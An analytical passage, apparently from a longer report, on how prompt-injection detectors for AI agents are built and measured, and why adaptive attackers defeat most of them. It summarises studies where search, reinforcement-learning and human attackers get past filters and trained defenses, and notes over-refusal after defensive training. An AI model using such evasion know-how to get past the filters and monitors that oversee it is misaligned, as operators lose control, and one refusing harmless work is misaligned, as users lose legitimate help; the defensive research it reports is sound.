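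Detection rates depended more on the kind of attack than on the collection it came from. Prompt-shield's rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of those that asked it to steal data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without the usual keywords. A stranger's request for bank statements, written in the tone of an accountant, would probably fall in the last group.

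### Small trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier by showing a small language model thousands of texts labelled harmless or malicious and adjusting the model until its scores agree with the labels. The resulting classifier contains no readable list of patterns. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a typical example, with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny for a language model. It reads up to 512 tokens at a time, about a page, and returns a score and a label, "benign" or "malicious". Developers have to split longer texts and scan the pieces separately.

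A detector's errors depend partly on how it splits the text. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* compared two modes of another classifier and found that checking each sentence separately caught more attacks than checking the full text, but also raised more false alarms.

According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds per page on a data-centre chip and the smaller one takes 19. The card also shows how developers set a threshold. They run the classifier on harmless text, find the score that only 1% of it exceeds, and measure how many attacks score higher. At this threshold, the larger version caught 97.5% of the English jailbreaks in a private test set and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The previous Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, even though it ranked a random attack above a random harmless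 text about 99% of the time. As Axelsson's arithmetic would suggest, a detector can rank texts almost perfectly overall and still be of little use at the low false positive rates people will tolerate.

Like the classifier Cisco added to Snort, Prompt Guard 2 still relies partly on enumerating known attacks. It can recognise a rewording that no rule anticipated, but it learned from attacks that people had collected. According to the model card, both versions focus on "explicit, known attack patterns". Meta dropped an earlier label for text that might merely cause a model to follow unintended instructions, because it found that category too broad to be useful. Meta also warns in the card that attackers may develop ways around the classifier.

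*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes more fully how such a collection is built. The researchers trained their classifier, since renamed PIGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Most of these came from 20 public datasets. The researchers noticed that the datasets contained few attacks in certain formats, such as spreadsheets, so they had a language model write 435 more examples in 17 formats, but they could not do the same for gaps they hadn't noticed.

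### A language model as judge

A judge is a general language model that receives the suspicious text with a question, such as whether the text tries to give the agent instructions. It answers yes or no, or gives a score. Developers can change the threshold by rewording the question or, if the judge gives scores, by moving the cut-off. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* found that a better cut-off raised the recall of a GPT-based judge from 64% to 87%, with only slightly more false positives.

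Judges can use context and follow a written policy, but they are usually slower. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a small classifier answered in about 0.04 seconds, while two guards built on larger models took 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The delay can be much longer on modest hardware. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a mid-sized open model on a single desktop-class computer. When asked directly, the model recognised 25% of 200 attacks. Putting the same model behind a set of additional judging steps raised recall to 94.5%, with one false alarm, but increased the median delay from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

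A detector can also miss attacks because it was trained to find something else. Some popular guard models were trained to detect harmful content in chats, and an injected instruction to upload a file may contain nothing harmful in that sense. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time without a defense and 44% with either guard. Simply adding explicit warnings about injections to the agent's own instructions reduced the rate to 14%. None of these attackers adapted to the defenses, though, so the warnings might work less well against someone who rewrites the attack.

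### Judging the task instead of the attack

A judge can also check whether a request belongs to the agent's job. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber. Each agent has a written allowlist of its purposes, and a language model decides whether an incoming request, or the agent's reply, fits the list. A ride-booking assistant would therefore refuse to give medical advice, even though the question is not an attack. To keep the list up to date, the system first runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and its operators add the legitimate requests they had left out.

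The researchers compared several versions of the judge on 2,180 messages. With only a general description of the agent, the judge wrongly approved 25% of the messages it should have blocked. With a refined allowlist, it wrongly approved 4.7% of those messages and blocked about 3.6% of the legitimate ones. A denylist alone caught 87% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the harmless requests outside the agent's job. Adding the denylist to the allowlist more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked, to 8.2%, and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

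The test favoured the allowlist, because the researchers used the same list to decide which messages the judge ought to block. They also refined its wording by studying the judge's mistakes. In a separate test on one of Uber's own agents, the model they chose approved 99% to 100% of ordinary requests, but also 15% of a set of generic attacks. Its median delay was 95 milliseconds, which is fast for a judge. The fastest model they tried blocked between a third and half of the ordinary requests.

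Pal and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the user and did not test injections in outside material. Such a judge may have trouble detecting those injections, because sending documents is a normal task for an email agent and an injected request for bank statements could fit the allowlist. An allowlist that a model interprets is also weaker than an allowlist of tool calls that ordinary software enforces, because the attacker's text can influence the model's interpretation.

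### Harmless text about attacks

Even without an adaptive attacker, detectors often flag harmless text that resembles an attack. Li and Liu built a test set, NotInject, to measure this. They identified words that were unusually common in attacks compared with harmless texts, then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one to three of them. "Ignore" is one such word, but people also use it to ask whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

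Each of the four open classifiers that Li and Liu tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of these sentences. The commercial Lakera Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did much better on NotInject but missed more attacks.

To find the cause, Li and Liu gave the first version of PIGuard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts from the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. PIGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary texts and NotInject. But Li and Liu created both NotInject and this remedy, and used a language model to write harmless sentences around suspicious words for both, so performance on real emails may differ.

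Newer guard models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other models stayed below 4% even with three, and two flagged none. A model can also have no false positives because it flags hardly anything, so the result means little without the model's recall. Munirathinam found the same trade-off when a new component that recognised reworded versions of stored attacks caught many more attacks in one collection but raised false alarms on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%.

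The problem also affects agents whose model has been trained to resist injections. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models on 289 attacks chosen to avoid obvious keywords and 61 harmless technical texts that contained them. One version of Llama 3 refused 83% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. After a well-known form of defensive training, it refused 37% of the attacks and 70% of the harmless texts. Another method reduced the refusal rate for attacks by less and caused hardly any false refusals, so the damage depends on the training method.

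### Two classifiers in three languages

In 2026 two researchers in Iraqi Kurdistan tested two widely used classifiers in English, Kurdish and Arabic. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, report these results for 284 attacks and 177 harmless inputs:

| Classifier | Measure | English | Kurdish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Recall | 44.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| ProtectAI | False positive rate | 2.1% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
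| Prompt Guard 2 | Recall | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ProtectAI's 97.6% recall in Kurdish is misleading because the classifier flagged harmless Kurdish text just as often. Its alarms therefore didn't help distinguish attacks from harmless text. The same was true in Arabic. A firm that used it to block email in Kurdish would lose nearly all its legitimate mail. With Prompt Guard 2, the firm would lose no legitimate mail but would be almost as exposed to attacks as without a detector.

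Prompt Guard 2 missed almost every attack in English too, so language cannot explain its failure. Meta's documentation reports a much higher recall, 97.5%, probably because Meta tested on a different kind of attack. Its classifier is designed to detect explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, while many of the attacks that Rassul and Rashid wrote are simply requests for the agent to do something, such as transfer money. The threshold may also have differed, because Meta chose one to suit its own test data.

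The numbers are rough. Judging from the percentages, the test had only about 40 harmless inputs each in Kurdish and Arabic, and Rassul and Rashid were comparing the classifiers with their own detector. But a gap between 97.5% and 1% is too large for sample size to explain. Recall depends on which attacks the testers collect, so a buyer can hardly tell from results on one collection how a classifier will do on another.

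### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Munirathinam ran a small adaptive test on the component that recognised reworded attacks. The component relied on a table of words with similar meanings. An attacker who knew the table reduced the number of attacks it detected from 19 out of 20 to none.

The largest study of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defenses. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The study was published online in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

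They used four attack methods, which all repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts.

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. The researchers considered these unreliable and used them on only one defense.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model receives rewards for getting closer to its goal and improves with practice.
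- In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, using feedback from the defended system, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defenses add or rearrange instructions in the model's input. The static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks with simulated tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against the third, RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks.

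Another three defenses train the model itself on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Two more defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel failed every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions from the two runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

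The remaining four are filters, and three of them are small classifiers of the kind described above. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with two models behind the filter.

| Filter | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
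| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

With Gemini, three of the filters let 90% or more of the adaptive attacks through. PIGuard let the fewest through, 71%, but nearly halved the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. Prompt Guard had little effect on either attacks or utility. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, and the researchers concluded that the filters could not have flagged them without many more false positives. They still recommend filters as a low-overhead way to block unsophisticated attacks.

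The human attackers did even better as a group. Nasr and colleagues could compare them with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, defense and model. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Single attempts failed much more often. With Prompt Guard in place, between 1% and 24% of submissions worked, depending on the model behind it. For most of these models, the rate was higher with the filter than without it. This probably doesn't mean that filters help attackers, because participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge and some submitted many careless attempts. But these results illustrate how a defense can stop most attempts and still fail against everyone who keeps trying.

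### How far these results carry

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. The search attack often needed few queries. Against the four filters with Gemini, the median successful attack took between 21 and 46 queries, not counting scenarios where the attack never succeeded.

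The attackers also received a lot of feedback. The search attack had access to the filter's confidence score, and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A stranger who emails the small firm sees neither. But Prompt Guard and PIGuard are free to download, so the stranger could test attacks on a copy first, as malware authors do with antivirus products. The stranger would still be at a disadvantage, because the copy would not show how the firm's agent responds.

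The researchers mostly attacked one defense at a time. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but give few details. They followed each defense's original test where they could, so the success rates are not comparable across all 12 defenses. They did test the four filters on the same tasks, but at settings that blocked very different amounts of legitimate work. PIGuard might lose its lead if operators relaxed it until it blocked as little legitimate work as Prompt Guard does.

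They also left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. They expected their attacks to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text could not change the plan. The results are therefore evidence against detectors and trained resistance, but not against bounding defenses.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

A later benchmark measured how much of the attacker's success depends on having several tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) set language models against each other in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or approve a paper it should reject. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded in earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in 945 contests.

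| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, and newer models may do better still. But success was increasing at round 15, so the final figures depend partly on when the researchers stopped. Results also varied widely around the averages. In the initial contests, attackers got a protected password out of Opus 60% of the time and out of each of the other two models 7% of the time, but only Gemini accepted forged reviews.

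Attackers also benefit from seeing how their earlier attempts went, so more attempts alone do not explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts that could see its earlier ones and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with the same number of attempts but no such history won none. Remembering earlier rounds also helped the defender, reducing the attack success rate from 57% to 31%.

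For the small firm, this suggests that it matters whether the agent replies to strangers. An attacker can learn from an agent that answers every email, but learns very little from one that only writes an internal report. The comparison is imperfect because Jain and colleagues tested models that had no separate detector or working tools and only wrote answers.

### Why a near-zero static score is weak evidence

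In tests by Nasr and colleagues, static attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, both with each defense tested and with no defense. The search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense. Because the static attacks failed even without a defense, a useless filter would also have appeared to block all of them.

Old attacks also stop working for reasons unrelated to the defense under test. Rassul and Rashid abandoned a second benchmark because fewer than 1% of its attacks still worked on current models, which left their detector nothing to find. Attacks also transfer poorly between models, which matters because a static collection consists largely of attacks developed against other systems. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the model they had originally worked on, 67% of the trials succeeded again, compared with only 12% against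 a different model.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how little a good static score should change a buyer's mind. Suppose the buyer thinks a new filter has a 20% chance of withstanding adaptive attackers. A filter that can withstand them would score near zero on a static test perhaps 95% of the time. Filters that cannot might do so 80% of the time, since most of the 12 defenses had reported such scores before they fell. The buyer's estimate should then rise to

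(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%

These probabilities are invented, and the 80% may be too high for filters in general, because researchers seldom publish a defense that fails its own test. Using 40% instead would raise the estimate to 37%, which is still too low to trust the filter with the bank statements. A poor static score is much more informative than a good one, because a filter that misses known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones.

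## Does a larger number of patterns mean better security?

A simple model helps to separate what a long list of patterns can achieve from what it can't. Suppose that attacks on email agents come in 100 families and that each pattern stops one family completely. Five families account for half of the attacks in ordinary traffic, another 45 for 35%, and the last 50 for the remaining 15%. The recall of a list is then the sum of the shares of the families it covers. A maker who starts with the most common families gets these results:

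| Patterns | Ordinary attacks stopped | Average gain per added pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 10 percentage points |
| 50 | 85% | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 100% | 0.3 points |

Adding patterns raises recall as long as attacks keep arriving in the same proportions. Even then, the count alone doesn't determine recall, because a maker who started with the 50 rarest families would also have 50 patterns but a recall of only 15%.

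Suppose an attacker knows which 50 families the list covers and picks one of the others. The list stopped 85% of ordinary attacks, but it stops none of this attacker's, and the result would be the same with 99 patterns.

An attacker who doesn't know the list and tries the families in random order needs an average of 101 / (u + 1) attempts to get through, where u is the number of uncovered families. That is about 2 attempts against 50 patterns, 17 against 95 and 51 against 99. If such an attacker can send the firm 50 messages a year, the chance that at least one gets past a list of 95 patterns in that year is about 97%.

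A nearly complete list slows this attacker down, but the delay depends on how many families are missing, which the count doesn't show. If there were 10,000 families, 95 patterns would hardly delay anyone. So a pattern count can track recall on a fixed stream of attacks, but a buyer can't use it to judge security against an attacker who chooses which attacks to try.

### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules is an open-source collection of rules, based on regular expressions, for detecting attacks on agents. Microsoft and Cisco use it in security products, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. It is a good test case because the project publishes its recall on many sets of attacks, including those where its recall is low.

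In May 2026 the project had more than 400 rules, which covered all 10 categories in an OWASP list of agent risks. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The rules also covered 78 of the 85 techniques in SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools. By mid-June the project had 652 rules. The table compares the May figures from Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, a package directory's copy of the documentation, with the figures in Agent Threat Rules' *agent-threat-rules*, the project's own description of version 3.5.0.

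| Test collection | Samples | Recall in May, over 400 rules | Recall in June, 652 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found in the wild | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| garak, all attack types | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The choice of collection affected recall far more than the 200 or so extra rules did. The extra rules caught about 170 more attacks in HackAPrompt, but recall fell slightly on both collections from garak, Nvidia's tool for testing language models. The project attributes one of these drops, from 98.0% to 97.2%, to the withdrawal of a single rule that had targeted a variant of one of garak's own attacks. The high recall on that collection is therefore probably due in part to rules written for the attacks it contains.

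HarmBench's low figure is a weak criticism of the rules, because HarmBench contains harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and the rules are meant to detect something else. The zeros on PromptBench and PromptInject are more serious. The project describes both as collections of paraphrased attacks and calls its result on them a coverage gap.

Adam Lin, who maintains the rules, told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. Rules can pass those tests and still have a recall of zero. A new rule needs only one example that it must match and one that it must not, and a mature rule needs five of each. Passing confirms that a rule matches what its author had in mind, but testing rules individually cannot measure what all 652 together miss.

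An older result suggests that the returns from adding rules diminish quickly. Agent Threat Rules' *Research* page reported 61.2% recall on 850 samples in the spring of 2026, when the project had about 100 rules. With 652 rules, recall on what appears to be the same collection was 63.6%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points from more than 500 additional rules. Many of the added rules may target attacks that this collection doesn't contain, in which case they could still be useful elsewhere.

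More rules can also mean more false alarms. By default, Agent Threat Rules runs all its rules and flags about 9% of 65,000 harmless samples. A strict setting, which uses only mature rules with an additional check, flags about 0.24% but catches fewer attacks. On the small firm's 1,000 monthly messages, the default would raise about 90 false alarms and the strict setting two or three. The firm should probably choose the strict setting if the scanner blocks mail automatically, but it would then no longer be running all 652 rules, and the recall figures in the table would be too high.

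### Several counts for one product

It isn't always clear what a count includes. Socket's page for a single version of Agent Threat Rules gives totals of 450, 444 and 421 rules. PkgStats' *agent-threat-rules* lists 419 rules containing more than 1,600 regular expressions, so the project could almost quadruple its headline number by counting expressions instead. Firmis advertises 287 rules in 21 categories in its documentation, but its *Threat Categories Reference* lists 209 rules in 16 categories. Outdated pages may explain some of these differences.

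A product may also contain patterns that it doesn't use. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defense with 93 regular expressions in seven categories. All 93 belong to a standalone rule engine that the full pipeline never calls. The pipeline, which adds further layers of checking, uses another rule module that gives different results.

Rules can become weaker while their number stays the same. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines rules in Sigma, a common format for searching computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, for instance for a legitimate program that behaves suspiciously. The study found that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Each one narrows what the rule can match and may give attackers something to imitate.

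A detector can do well with no countable patterns. prodnull's *Evaluation Results* describes a scanner for coding agents that has 240 regular-expression rules in 34 categories. The rules caught 23% of attacks, while a small trained classifier in the same product caught 94%. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on other samples from the collection used to test it. On material from an independent source, it caught every attack but also flagged 43% of the harmless samples.

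### 58,674 rules for agent skills

An agent skill is an add-on package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. A malicious skill might tell the agent to upload the user's passwords. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested ways to detect such skills, starting with 115,209 rules from public collections. They removed nearly half of the rules because they were duplicates or unusable, which left 58,674.

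Their system gives a group of language models evidence about a skill, and the models decide whether the skill is malicious. The static findings are the rules' matches in the skill's files. For the runtime evidence, an agent tries out the skill in an isolated sandbox, and the system records what happens. The researchers tested the same language models with different evidence on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

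They summarised the results as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either precision or recall is low. The full system flagged 68 of the 80 malicious skills and 5 of the harmless ones. Its precision was 68/73, or 93%, and its recall was 68/80, or 85%, so its F1 was 0.89.

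| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the skill only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Text and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Text, static findings and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

When added to runtime evidence, static findings from 58,674 rules helped the models catch five more malicious skills and raised F1 by 0.04. This gain could be luck, because even if the findings caused no new misses, chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as five to zero about 6% of the time. Without runtime evidence, the static findings cut false alarms from 21 to 3 but doubled the number of malicious skills the models missed.

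The researchers didn't vary the number of rules, so the results don't show whether 5,000 well-chosen rules would have worked as well. Most of the rules came from collections for general malware detection, so they are less suited to detecting malicious instructions in plain English.

Truong-Le and colleagues also checked whether a skill that sets off more rules is more likely to be malicious. They ran public rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for signatures, and got an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. The medians were almost identical. At a cut-off of 11 alerts, the best they had found on other data, YARA caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 that flagging every skill would have scored.

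F1 depends heavily on the share of samples that are malicious, and more than half of the skills in the test were malicious. If one skill in a hundred were malicious and the full system kept the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would fall from 0.89 to about 0.17, for the reason Axelsson gave.

### Do patterns use up the supply of attacks?

Adding patterns would be more promising if each one used up part of a limited supply of attacks. Security researchers once had a similar debate about software flaws. Suppose a program is released with N flaws, and people find them at a rate proportional to the number that remain. The number they find per month after t months is then

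N × b × e^(−bt)

where b is a constant that sets how quickly the supply runs down. If fixing flaws uses them up, discoveries should become rarer over time.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for this decline in four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear trend. He could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate. If they do, the supply of flaws is effectively infinite, and fixing one hardly reduces what is left for attackers. But he did not show that the rate was constant, and his data often didn't record exactly when a flaw entered a program.

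Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), studied the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They used its source code history to trace when each flaw entered the system. Of the flaws present at the start, people reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that 68% of these flaws had been found by the end.

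This is good evidence of depletion, though it was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of those flaws. Ozment's earlier study, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but he later added a note that the new analysis should replace the earlier one. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched, so some of the decline might reflect waning interest. But *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of data on Firefox, and also concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable.

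Natural-language attacks seem closer to the case that worried Rescorla. A patch removes a flaw from the program, which stops every attack on it, while a pattern blocks only some of the messages that exploit a flaw and leaves the flaw in the model. OpenBSD also changed slowly, with at least 61% of its code unchanged after 7.5 years. Attackers can phrase a malicious request in practically unlimited ways, and new models and tools give them new things to try.

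Rescorla also cites an argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that a large number of flaws, each unlikely to be found, favours the attacker, because the attacker needs only one of them while the defender has to find them all. The maker of a pattern list is in much the same position as the defender when facing the 50 rare families in the model above.

However, some evidence suggests that learning from known attacks can help against unseen ones. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the ways agents can fail "inherently open-ended", yet its system, HARD, improves by learning from past failures. A language model examines successful attacks and revises the agent's defenses. On attacks kept out of this process, the success rate was 1.0% for injections in outside material and between 6.7% and 15.4% for three other kinds of attack. Existing handcrafted defenses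 let through 13% to 66%. HARD also outperformed them against adaptive attackers.

Learning from failures helped, so the new attacks must have had something in common with old ones. Holm's old Snort rules also caught some newer attacks. But HARD can also change which of the model's proposed actions the software carries out, so we can't conclude from its results that a longer list of patterns would have worked as well.

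A maker could test whether the supply of new attacks is running out by recording how well each version of its list catches attacks that first appear after that version's release. If the supply is running out, later versions should miss a smaller share of these attacks, or new kinds of attack should become rarer. The total number of patterns can rise whether or not this is happening.

### Why counts sell

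Buyers can compare pattern totals at a glance, and makers can increase them without hiring anyone to attack the product. Category coverage has the same appeal. A maker assigns each rule to one or more items on a published list, such as OWASP's, and can call an item covered after assigning it a single rule. A buyer who has to show an auditor that the firm has considered every item may find "10 out of 10" especially attractive.

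Category coverage can stop rising long before a product detects attacks well. Agent Threat Rules covered 78 of the 85 SAFE-MCP techniques when it had 100 rules, and still covered 78 when it had 652. The project's own categories range from 3 rules for attacks on the model itself to 223 for prompt injection, yet each would count equally in a coverage score. A category can also be called "covered" without even one detection rule. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Risk Taxonomy* advertises "10/10 covered" for the OWASP list, but it describes a classification of risks there.

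If a product has no rules for a category of attack, such as malicious tool descriptions, the buyer can identify that gap without running a test. Adding one rule to the category removes this warning, even if the rule catches very little.

Advertising totals also gives makers an incentive to split rules. Suppose one regular expression matches any of three verbs followed by any of four nouns. The maker could replace it with twelve rules, one for each combination, which would match the same messages but raise the advertised total by eleven. Splitting a rule can be useful, because operators can then switch off only the part that causes false alarms. A buyer who sees only the total cannot tell whether the maker split rules for that reason or to raise the count.

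Automation makes the total even less informative. When a slower detector at Agent Threat Rules finds a new attack, software turns the finding into a regular-expression rule. According to Agent Threat Rules, this process increased the collection from 462 to 652 rules. The increase seems to have taken less than a week, as Snyk's *agent-threat-rules* lists 464 rules for a version released on 11 June 2026, and the project was testing the version with 652 by 16 June. When rules can be added this quickly, a large total no longer implies that people spent a lot of time studying attacks.

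The project's home page says "growth was never the point" and gives false positive rates for both the strict and default settings. Still, its headline combines the new total of 652 rules with the older garak recall of 98.0%.

Some vendors publish more useful mappings. For each risk on the OWASP lists, Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* describes what the company's detectors contribute and what depends on controls in the customer's own system. Whether the small firm's agent should have a send tool is one of those customer controls, so the firm must decide it however many rules a vendor supplies.

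## Does a larger number of guards mean better security?

Security guides often advise developers to stack several guards around a model, so that one catches what another misses. The usual argument is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose the small firm puts two guards between its inbox and its agent, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the second guard also misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, only 1% get past both. On the same assumption, three guards would let through 0.1%, and six would let through one attack in a million. If that assumption held, the number of guards would be an excellent measure of security.

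But the attacks that get past the first guard are probably harder to recognise than most, so the second guard might miss half of them.

### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ be the share of attacks that the first guard misses and p₂ the share that the second misses. The share that both miss is exactly

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is zero if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the guards miss exactly the same attacks.

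The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Let M₁ equal 1 when the first guard misses an attack and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ the same way for the second. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is this average minus p₁p₂. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

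If two guards each miss 10% of attacks, their joint miss rate depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. The rate is 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1, in which case the second guard adds nothing. A negative ρ brings the rate below 1%, and at about −0.11 no attack would get past both guards.

A correlated guard can therefore still be useful, but less so than multiplication implies. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that the formula applies only when both guards check the same input. It does not apply when an attacker writes a different prompt for each guard, or when one guard changes the text before the next one checks it.

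### Programs that fail together

Supporters of N-version programming made a similar argument. In this method, several people independently write a program for the same job, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Supporters assumed that the versions would also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random test cases.

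Six versions never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the cases right. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 cases where at least two failed.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared mistakes, because students at both universities made them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption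 predicts, not that it never works.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that differences in difficulty are enough to cause such joint failures. Suppose q is the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability q². Over all inputs,

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

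The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

A second guard helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard to detect, and a guard misses 55% of those but only 5% of the rest, so it misses 10% overall. If a second guard has the same miss rates on the same two groups, 3.25% of attacks get past both guards, even if their misses are unrelated within each group. That is more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

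Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the second guard's hard attacks are a different 10%, all of them easy for the first guard, the joint miss rate is 0.75%, which is lower than if the guards failed independently. The theory therefore implies that guards should differ in which attacks are hard for them, however many guards there are. But as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, it assumes that inputs arrive in fixed proportions. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard for both guards can break that assumption by sending only those.

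### Combining antivirus engines

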